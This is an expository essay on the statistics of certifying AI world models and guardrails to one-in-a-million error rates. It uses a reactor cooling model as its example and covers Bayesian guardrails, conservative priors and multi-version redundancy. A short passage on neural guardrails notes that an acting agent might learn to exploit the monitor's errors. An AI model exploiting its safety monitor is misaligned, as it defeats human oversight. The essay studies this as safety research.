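Searching for the worst prior, rather than choosing one that only looks pessimistic, matters a great deal. Suppose an assessor assumes that, if the model is inadequate, every error probability between zero and one is equally likely. An inadequate model would then be expected to err every other minute, but Strigini and Povyakalo show that a short clean record rules out nearly all of those error probabilities. After 3,700 clean minutes and with the same 99% credence, this prior puts the chance of error below one in a billion for the next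 minute and at 2.7 in a million for the next year. The worst-case figures are one in a million and almost 1%, so nearly all of the apparent safety over the year comes from assuming that inadequate models err often.

### From the next minute to the next year

After 3,700 clean minutes, the most harmful error rate for the following year is about one in 100,000 minutes, rather than about one in 3,700. An error at that rate would probably not have appeared in three days, but at least one is almost certain in the following year. The assessor gave inadequate models a credence of 1%, and three days of observation hardly change the credence in models with this error rate.

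| Credence in adequacy | Error-free minutes for one in a million in the next minute | Worst-case chance of an error in the year after that record | Error-free years for one in a million in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3,700 | 0.96% | 3,700 |
| 90% | 40,000 | 7.7% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 280,000 | 24% | 280,000 |

The same numbers appear in the second and last columns because the formula also works when each step is a year. A 99% credence shortens the record needed for a yearly claim of one in a million from 3.0 million years to 3,700 years.

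The method is useful for more modest claims. With 99% credence that the system is fault-free, one clean year lowers the worst-case chance of an error in the next year to 0.25%, and 5.7 clean years lower it to 0.06%. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars. If the credence that it is fault-free is only 50% and the fleet has run for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is still above 80%.

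But the record adds less as the claim covers a longer period. Over a long enough future, the worst-case probability of no errors falls back to $\theta$. To claim from a short record that the chance of error over the plant's whole life is one in a million, an assessor would need a credence in adequacy of about 99.9999% before the test began.

Extending the single-minute figure to a year with the product rule gives 41%. This is a safe upper bound but far too high, because the assessor is 99% sure that the model will never err. Bishop and colleagues warn that each question needs its own worst prior. Reusing a prior can also make an assessor too optimistic. Under the worst prior for the next minute, 3,700 clean minutes seem to raise the credence in adequacy from 99% to 99.6%, but if inadequate models instead err once in a million years, the record leaves the credence at 99%. Bishop and colleagues'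 finding that a long clean record can bring credence in fault-freeness close to certainty, however small it was at first, calls for the same caution. It depends on the prior they chose for the next demand, which excludes arbitrarily small failure rates.

More detailed beliefs can improve the result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for an assessor who divides failure probabilities into any number of ranges and gives a credence for each. Suppose the assessor of the cooling model is 99% sure that it is adequate, and gives 0.9% to error rates above one in 100,000 per minute and 0.1% to lower ones. A year without errors almost rules out the higher range. The paper's formula then gives a chance of at most about 0.11% of ever seeing an error, however long the plant runs.

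Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the 0.1% credence in errors too rare for a year's record to reveal. To make that figure small, the assessor needs a reason to think that an inadequate model would err often. Earlier researchers proposed using a lower limit on how often any fault causes errors, but Strigini and Povyakalo object that one can rarely establish such a limit. It is hard to show by experiment that an event is impossible when nobody has seen it and it would be rare even if it were possible.

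Salako and Muhammad also measure how much more testing a cautious prior requires. With a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 failure-free demands to be about 99% sure that a system will handle the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in ten thousand. With the worst prior that matches those probabilities, the number of demands rises to 46,861. The uniform prior therefore seemed to save about nine-tenths of the testing, but that saving depended on details that the assessor might not be able to justify. They say that for ultra-high reliability, the partial beliefs must themselves strongly influence the result.

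A clean record under one controller may also give no protection once the controller changes. The credence in adequacy can stay the same if the stated domain covers everything the new controller might do. But the new controller might immediately enter a situation that the model gets wrong, so the chance of an error at the next step could be as high as the original 1%.

### When the record goes wrong

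A single model error shows that the model is inadequate, so the assessor's credence in its adequacy drops to zero. If the assessor has expressed no other beliefs, the worst case is a model that errs at every step, however many correct predictions came before. Salako and Muhammad think it is a mistake to dismiss this as too conservative, because the assessor has given no reason to exclude it. An assessor who wants to keep a useful bound after an error also needs evidence about how often an inadequate model is likely to err. Under the three-range prior, a single failure raises the number of demands needed from 46,861 to 52,320.

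Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a product reputed to be practically free of design faults fails in a way its design could explain, engineers normally take it out of service and look for the fault. If they repair it, they have a new product and need a new prior. The cooling model's engineers would do the same, but they should not simply give the repaired model the old credence of 99%, because they now know that their method can produce an inadequate model.

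A clean record can also reduce confidence in a bound on the error rate. Salako and Zhao found that this can happen when tests might depend on one another and the assessor has only weak prior evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the cooling model errs once per million minutes, with the errors scattered at random. The remaining 10% is for a rate of two per million, with errors in bursts of about 100 minutes. The chance of seeing no error in 3.0 million minutes is 5% if errors are scattered and 94% if they come in bursts, because bursts start so rarely. After such a record, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most one in a million falls from 90% to 32%.

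Credence in adequacy cannot fall in this way. An adequate model always produces a clean record, so no alternative can explain the record better.

### What could justify a credence of 99%

An expert's judgment is weak support for such a figure. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see comparatively few products and seldom find out how reliable the best ones are. The same is probably true of people who build reactor models.

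A development method's record is better evidence. By the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ rule, eight adequate models in eight attempts support a credence of 90% in the next one, and 98 in 98 support 99%. If the 99th model is inadequate, credence in the next one falls to $99/101$, so a single failure almost doubles the doubt, from 1% to about 2%.

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes the share of a process's programs that would be perfect from an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby defined the first quantity. Zhao suggests using the expected value of that share as the initial confidence in a particular program, then updating it with evidence about that program. The reactor's engineers would base their initial confidence on the record of 98 earlier models, then update it with results from a few days of testing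 the new one.

The rule assumes all the models are alike in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini find no accepted measure of such similarity for software. They ask, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is enough like building one that carries out a pilot's commands electronically. A team with 98 good models of water-cooled reactors may do less well with its first model of a gas-cooled reactor. Littlewood and Strigini also say that software engineers have often made strong claims for new methods with little evidence of success.

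An even bigger problem is that nobody has fully observed whether the earlier models were adequate. At most, engineers know that each one passed careful checks and ran for a long time without an error. If all 98 ran for ten years without an error, the rule supports a 99% credence that the next one will do the same, which is a weaker claim than adequacy. If every one of them had an error rate of one in 10,000 years, none would be adequate, but there would still be a 91% chance of seeing no error in their combined 980 years of operation.

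Strigini and Povyakalo respond by weakening the claim slightly. They replace perfection with "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability so close to zero that the difference does not matter for the period in question. Zhao develops a similar idea, since a long record without failures is about as likely with an extremely small failure probability as with perfection.

This works well for the next minute. An error rate of one in 10,000 years is about $1.9\times10^{-10}$ per minute, which adds almost nothing to one in a million. But over a year it is one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure the engineers want. To support one in a million for a year, they would need to know that the earlier models err less than once in a million years, and they would face the same problem of observation they started with.

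Another argument starts from the checks. Suppose a team's models typically leave out five important mechanisms before an audit, and the audit finds each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is $0.99^5$, or about 95%. To be 99% confident that it found them all, the team would need an audit that finds each one with a probability of about 99.8%. Strigini and Povyakalo note that estimates of this kind also depend on past cases in which someone knew the true number of faults. If auditors tend to miss the same mechanisms that the modellers forgot, both the 99% and the 95% will be too high.

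Researchers have begun to give such arguments better support. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues derive cautious claims from the operating experience of earlier, similar systems in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*. A submission to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes one study in this line of research as contract work for a nuclear industry forum, intended to support reactor safety cases.

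Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an experiment to test whether following a certification standard justifies confidence that software is free of faults, and whether that confidence leads to sound predictions. They want an experiment because safety-critical software should show no faults in its final checks and no failures in use. World-model builders could start collecting similar records now, though at a few models a year it would take decades to reach 98 models.

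### Whether any model can be adequate

One could object that the credence should be zero from the start, since every model is false. The method would then fail, because without a positive $\theta$ or some other stated belief, the worst prior makes the next step almost certain to go wrong, however long the clean record is.

A model does not have to be exact to be adequate, so the objection does not hold. A cooling model with a slightly wrong heat capacity is still adequate if the readings always stay within its predicted ranges. Strigini and Povyakalo similarly count as software faults only defects that would violate a safety requirement in the system's intended use, so a program with a misspelled menu can be free of faults.

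A better version of the objection is that, over an unlimited time, a real plant will almost certainly go outside any range narrow enough to be useful. An earthquake may break a pipe, or a contractor may install the wrong valve. If the stated domain includes everything that could ever happen at the plant, a credence of 99% in the model's adequacy is hard to defend.

The engineers can narrow the domain, for example to 40 years of operation with approved parts and no earthquake above a certain strength. A high credence then becomes more reasonable, but the guarantee no longer covers anything outside those conditions. If the plant leaves its domain once in 10,000 years on average, this adds about one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event the proof does not cover. Geologists can estimate how often strong earthquakes happen from records much longer than the life of any plant. The engineers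 would have to estimate how often valves are wrongly installed from mistakes at similar plants, and they have no frequency to look up for a hazard nobody has thought of.

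## Bayesian learners that keep many world models

The engineers have 99% credence in the cooling model, and conservative Bayesian inference covers the remaining 1% by assuming the worst error rate. They could instead list the other ways the plant might behave. Each becomes a world model with its own prior weight, and every reading shifts weight towards the models that predicted it best. The controller then avoids any action that is dangerous under any still-plausible model.

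Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out what such a scheme can guarantee. They call the world models theories. Before each action, a guardrail program calculates the probability of harm under the theories and blocks the action if a cautious estimate exceeds a threshold. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives must be at least the true one. The posterior determines which theories are plausible enough to include.

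The main results assume that the theories form a list, which may be infinite, and that the true theory is on it with a prior weight above zero.

### Independent observations

The simpler result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories describe the same distribution. The posterior weight of the true theory, $\tau^*$, then tends to one. After some number $N$ of observations, it has more weight than any rival and keeps its lead. From then on, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior weight $P$ by its probability of harm $h$ and pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product. This gives

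$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the most weight, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*)$ shows that $\tilde\tau$ gives at least the true probability of harm.

The theorem does not give a value for $N$. Bengio and colleagues show that each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by, on average, the relative entropy between them. Relative entropy measures how much the two theories' predictions differ, and it is tiny if they disagree only about a rare event. Suppose the harm is a stuck valve, which happens in two of every million minutes. A rival theory puts the rate at one per million, agrees with the true theory about everything else, and starts with a thousand times the true theory's weight. If the log odds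 grew at their average rate, the guardrail would need about 31 years of readings to stop using the rival's figure, and the valve would have stuck about 32 times by then.

### Data of any kind

A reactor's readings depend on one another and on the controller's past actions, so the engineers need a result that does not assume independence. In the general version, each theory is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. The true theory's weight may not tend to one, but there is a limit to how far it is likely to fall.

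Let $w$ be the truth's current posterior weight and $p(z)$ the probability it gives to the next observation $z$. Let $m(z)$ be the average of the probabilities that all the theories give to $z$, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' theorem changes the truth's weight to $w\,p(z)/m(z)$. If the truth generates the observations, the average of the reciprocal of this new weight is

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{w\,p(z)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_z m(z) \le \frac{1}{w}$$

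where the sums run over observations that are possible under the truth. The reciprocal therefore does not increase on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching a thousand times its price, an investor could buy it, wait to sell at that price, and expect a profit. In general, its chance of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The reciprocal grows by that factor when the truth's posterior falls to $\delta$ times its prior. So under the true theory, the chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$, however long the plant runs.

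This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the true theory assigns probability $\delta$ to a particular first observation, a rival theory assigns it probability 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If the true theory's prior weight is small, this observation reduces it to roughly $\delta$ times its initial value, and later data cannot restore it. This happens with probability $\delta$.

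To use the result, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true theory stays in this plausible set at every step. While the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns is at least the true probability.

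The chance of harm in $n$ steps is at most $\delta + nC$, because $\delta$ counts only once for the whole life of the plant, while the guardrail's threshold $C$ counts at every step. To keep that chance to one in a million over a year, the engineers could set $\delta$ to one in two million and $C$ to about $10^{-12}$ per minute.

### What one in a million does to the permitted actions

If the true theory has a prior weight of $10^{-3}$ and the engineers want $\delta$ to be one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-9}$. Every theory with a posterior weight above one in a billion then has to stay in the plausible set, and any of them can block an action.

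Experience rules out such theories slowly. Suppose a theory with a prior weight of $10^{-3}$ gives a certain pump setting a one-in-a-million chance of harm per minute, while theories with nearly all the remaining weight call the setting harmless. Each minute at that setting without harm multiplies the theory's weight by about 0.999999, so its weight falls below one in a billion after 13.8 million harm-free minutes, or 26 years. The zero-failure bound requires the same number of harm-free minutes to support a one-in-a-million claim at 99.9999% confidence. With a prior weight of only $10^{-8}$, the theory would fall below one in a billion after 4.4 years, but someone would have to justify that prior.

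*AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a more hopeful estimate from the proposal for Scientist AI, a design for an AI that forms theories of the world without acting on it. On this estimate, the length of the leading theories limits how much information the learner needs from the real world. Dismissing the theory about the pump takes only about 20 bits, but a clean minute supplies about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

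There are no data on untried settings. Consider a theory that matches the leading one except that it predicts one untried setting will melt the fuel. The two theories have made identical predictions so far, so their relative weights have not changed, and they never will, because the guardrail forbids the setting. The number of such theories depends on the prior. If the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description, one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits. Suppose it takes 15 bits to add "this setting melts the fuel" to the leading theory and another 10 to pick one of about a thousand untried settings. Once the leading theory has nearly all the weight, each of these modified theories still has a weight of about 3 in 100 million. That is above one in a billion, so the guardrail blocks all thousand settings.

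Such alarming theories also have a use. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that keeps its most probable world models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. For any event $E$ that has never happened, they consider a model that matches the truth until $E$ happens and gives no reward ever after. While this model is in the set, the agent avoids $E$, even if nobody has described $E$ to it. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

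$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the truth's prior weight and $c_E$ is the alarming model's prior weight divided by the truth's. If both are $10^{-3}$, a one-in-a-million guarantee requires the kept models to cover all but $10^{-12}$ of the posterior. The agent cannot tell an alarming model of a harmless pump setting from one of a real disaster without trying the setting.

Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose the action. They prove that its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. They also argue that the truth's small prior matters less than it seems, because the posterior after many mentor-chosen steps could serve as a new prior with much more weight on the truth. This works for features of the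 plant that show up in the mentor's record. If the truth includes a rare hazard that has not yet occurred, however, the record slightly favours the theory that leaves it out.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small problem in which they could calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten random binary features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which of an action's features count towards its average reward, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of one. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the device explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best action, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible vectors, so the true vector is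 always included, with a prior of about $10^{-3}$.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. When $\alpha$ was near one, the guardrail from the general result rarely blocked an action, and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was near zero, it blocked almost everything, which left few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior. The guardrail from the simpler result was also very cautious, although its assumption of independent data did not hold. A guardrail given the true theory, included for comparison, had almost no explosions at strict thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1, since 25 actions, each with that risk, have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

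The highest probability of harm in the plausible set exceeded the true probability more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for large $\alpha$, it was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, so the good overall result came from less dangerous actions.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, a one-in-a-million $\delta$ requires an $\alpha$ just below $10^{-9}$. If a wrong theory's predicted average is off by one unit for every action the agent takes, its weight relative to the truth would typically be about four in a million after 25 steps and would reach one in a billion after about 41, so such theories would usually stay in the set for the whole episode. Even with that $\alpha$, the experiment could not have confirmed a one-in-a-million guarantee, because 10,000 episodes without an explosion show only that the explosion rate is below 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

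### When the truth is not on the list

Bengio and colleagues also describe the case where the learner's theories don't include the true one. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If several theories tie, the posterior may never settle on one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%, and gives them equal prior weight. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is ordinary. That surplus makes the odds about $4\times10^{17}$ to one in favour of one wrong theory, and later tosses can reverse them. Even with $\alpha$ at $10^{-9}$, the plausible set would contain only the theory with the higher posterior at that point.

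The theory closest to the truth overall can be badly wrong about harm, because relative entropy depends mostly on common events. Suppose the reactor's valve sticks once per million minutes and the learner has two theories with equal prior weight. Theory A predicts temperatures perfectly but puts the valve's sticking rate at once per billion minutes. Theory B has the correct sticking rate, but its temperature predictions are off by 0.007 degrees. Ordinary readings have a standard deviation of half a degree. On average, B's weight falls below one in a billion within about five months. A stuck valve would multiply B's odds by a thousand, but ordinary temperature readings would cancel that gain in seven weeks. The guardrail would then use a sticking rate that is a thousand times too low, although one of its theories had the correct rate from the start.

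A longer list is more likely to include the truth but leaves less weight for it. Cohen and Hutter suggest listing essentially all computable world models, which would make it easy to accept that the truth is included. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the truth to be on the list and support this with a similar argument, that one can express every known scientific model in natural language, mathematics or code. With the prior that halves for each bit, however, a 1,000-bit theory, about 125 characters of text, starts with a weight of about $10^{-301}$. A one-in-a-million $\delta$ then requires an $\alpha$ below $10^{-307}$. A short list of detailed reactor models would give each a useful weight, but the engineers would have little reason to believe that one of them was exactly true.

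In practice, an adequate theory would be enough, even if it were not exactly true. But the martingale argument protects only the theory that generates the data. In the valve example, it did not protect B, even though B was right about the danger.

### A term for what the model leaves out

Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements have long tried to include the simulation's errors in the calculation. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed treating each measurement as a sum,

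$$y(x) = f(x,\theta) + d(x) + \text{noise}$$

where $f$ is the simulation, $x$ describes the operating conditions, $\theta$ contains unknown physical constants, and $d$ is the discrepancy between the simulation and the real system. As *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, fitting $\theta$ without $d$ tends to bias the constants, because they have to make up for the simulation's faults. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $d$ a Gaussian-process prior, which expresses beliefs about how smooth the discrepancy is and how much it varies.

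The measurements show only the sum of the simulator's output and its discrepancy. Suppose the simulated temperature rise of the coolant is $\theta x$ at power level $x$, and measurements between levels 1 and 2 show a rise of $2x$. Two explanations fit equally well, however many measurements the engineers take in that range. The first is that $\theta = 2$ and there is no discrepancy, and the second is that $\theta = 1.5$ and the discrepancy over this range is $0.5x$. At level 10, the first predicts a rise of 20 degrees. If the prior pulls the discrepancy back to zero far from the data, as a common choice of prior does, the second predicts 15 degrees.

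Later work confirmed that this is a general problem. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior on the discrepancy can affect the estimated constants no matter how much data arrive. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites earlier results that a smooth discrepancy, or several kinds of measurement that depend on the same constants, makes it easier to separate the discrepancy from the constants. But *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) finds that analysts seldom know enough to choose an informative prior.

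Prediction is less affected. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) shows that the method's predictions can approach the true response even though its estimates of the constants can be unreasonable. An engineer who only wants temperatures at power levels with plenty of measurements may not need to separate the model's output from the discrepancy. A safety claim also has to cover conditions with few or no measurements, where the prior largely determines the discrepancy. A smooth correction to the temperature curve also would not reveal that a valve can suddenly stick.

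### Sets of probabilities

Another response is to stop assigning probabilities where there are no grounds for them, which economists and philosophers call Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making under this uncertainty, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and judges each policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agents for simple problems. They consider it implausible that any tractable list of world models includes the true one, partly because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. In one test, an agent chooses between two arms whose chances of paying out may change at every step. The agent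 is given only the ranges, which are 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It ignores a long run of better results from the first arm, because an adversary could have arranged them. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, though Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm.

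Another of their tests measured how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world, the better arm occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

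| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped greatly when the Bayesian agent's prior was wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it prevented the few catastrophes but raised median regret about a hundredfold.

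In both tests, the experimenters deliberately chose a set that included the truth. If the second arm's chance of paying out fell to 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 would no longer hold. For the reactor, the engineers could say that the chance of a stuck valve is between zero and one in a million per minute, without saying which values are more likely. The agent would then plan for the upper end. To show by observation that the upper end is high enough, the engineers would still need 5.7 years without a stuck valve, at 95% confidence. A wider set would need less evidence but would permit fewer actions.

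### Networks that approximate the posterior

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic list of theories, so a practical guardrail would use a neural network to estimate it. The 2024 paper lists the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, including the danger that the agent proposing the actions learns to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues also note that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. Finding a dangerous theory with a weight of one in a billion by sampling from the posterior would take about a billion samples on average.

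Rare dangers are also a weak training signal. Suppose the exact posterior gives a stuck valve a probability of one in a million, while the network gives one in a billion. With the usual logarithmic loss, this thousandfold error raises the average loss by only about six millionths. Ordinary errors on common events could easily hide a difference this small.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the network's answers approach the posterior's on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will face in use. They prove from this that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare. For example, the network would make such a mistake if it put the probability of harm below half of some small threshold when the posterior put it above the threshold. They leave out corrections for finite data and computing power, so the result does not establish how much training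 is enough. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that such mistakes affect fewer than one question in a million, a developer would again need 3.0 million clean results, each checked against the exact posterior.

The main safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns a different danger, that training will produce a network that systematically underestimates harm across many questions. They argue that such networks are rare and that training does not favour them, because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, and they leave open whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If the posterior gives a stuck valve a probability that is a thousand times too low, a network that reproduces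 the posterior perfectly will make the same error.

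## Redundancy, monitoring and smoothness as substitutes for testing

The engineers could supplement the cooling model with a second model built by another team, a simple shutdown system, or an alarm that sounds when the plant leaves the predicted ranges. They might also know a physical limit on how sharply the plant's behaviour can change. With any of these, a short record of observation can support a much smaller figure than it otherwise would, as long as some further assumption holds. This helps only if the engineers can check that assumption with less observation than the assumption saves.

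### Three versions and a vote

Butler and Finelli work through the case of three programs that three teams write from the same specification. A voter compares their outputs and takes the majority, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same execution. If each version fails with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3\times10^{-12}$$

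Testing each version to one in a million takes 3.0 million failure-free executions at 95% confidence, or 9 million for all three. Testing the voted system directly to $3\times10^{-12}$ would take a trillion. Assuming independence therefore reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of about 110,000. For a program that runs once a second, the assumption implies a failure probability of about $1.1\times10^{-8}$ per hour, in the ultra-reliable region. Without it, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

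Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in hardware components occur independently if the components have separate housings and power supplies. But design mistakes come from human reasoning, and physical separation doesn't keep two teams from making the same error.

Let $E_i$ be the event that version $i$ fails on a given execution. Whatever the dependence between versions,

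$$P_{\text{sys}} = P(E_1 \wedge E_2) + P(E_1 \wedge E_3) + P(E_2 \wedge E_3) - 2P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge E_3)$$

The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no joint probability $P(E_i \wedge E_j)$ can be larger than $P_{\text{sys}}$. If $P_{\text{sys}}$ is below $10^{-9}$, every joint probability must be too. The formula also doesn't multiply these terms by any other small number. An assessor must therefore show that they are ultra-small or find another way to show that $P_{\text{sys}}$ is. Butler and Finelli concede that another way is logically possible, but they think the chance of finding one is extremely remote. It would require a formula for calculating the joint probabilities from quantities that short tests can measure. They see little hope of deriving such a formula from fundamental laws, and experiments could confirm it only for systems unreliable enough to fail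 during the experiment.

A long test without a joint failure is weak evidence of independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate in the example is one in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, although each version would fail about nine times. Someone who took this result as proof of independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

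### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using programs that failed often enough to measure. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they had checked with particular care.

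Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California, which failed on only 936 inputs in total, failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

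Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the computers worked with limited precision, so the programs failed in borderline cases. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested only for an angle of zero and forgot that the points also line up at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

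They caution that the result concerns one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

The same data show that redundancy helps. Among three versions picked at random from the 27, at least two fail together on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with 702 for a single version. A majority vote would therefore be about 19 times more reliable than one program, but about 34 times less reliable than if the versions failed independently. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, likewise regard diversity as a good way to build reliable systems but a poor basis for calculating how reliable a particular system is.

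Littlewood and Miller explained such results by differences in difficulty between inputs. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a program from team A fails on input $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for team B. As Littlewood and Rushby summarise the analysis, the probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is

$$p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averages and the covariance measures how far the two teams find the same inputs difficult. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. Both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the product of the two rates. The teams never influenced each other in this example. The dependence comes entirely from the inputs.

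The covariance can also be zero or negative if the two teams' methods have trouble with different inputs, so it is better to require different methods than to leave the difference to chance. But a one-in-a-million claim requires the covariance to be no more than about a millionth, and nobody can establish that by examining the teams' methods. Burns and Littlewood judge that assessing the dependence is essentially as hard as assessing the whole system as a black box. For world models, the hard inputs are likely to be the rare ones. If a valve in the cooling circuit has never stuck, neither team modelling the circuit would have data on what happens when it does.

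### Ensembles of learned models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest redundancy as a way to strengthen empirical evidence. If two components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. Their examples are a car that uses several kinds of sensor to detect objects, and an ensemble of models that looks for malicious inputs. They state that the failures must be independent, but do not say how a developer would establish this.

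Redundancy appears to cut the testing the reactor needs by a factor of about a thousand. If their errors were independent, two cooling models that each err at most once in a thousand minutes would err together at most once in a million minutes. Showing the once-in-a-thousand rate for each model at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 error-free minutes, while showing the once-in-a-million rate directly takes about 3 million.

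To check independence, the engineers could look at the minutes in which the first model errs and see whether the second errs too. The squared rate holds only if the second model errs in no more than one in a thousand of those minutes. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 errors of the first model with none shared. If the first model errs once in a thousand minutes, that takes 3 million minutes, as long as testing the pair directly. If the models share 1% of their errors, they err together once in 100,000 minutes, which is ten times the claimed rate.

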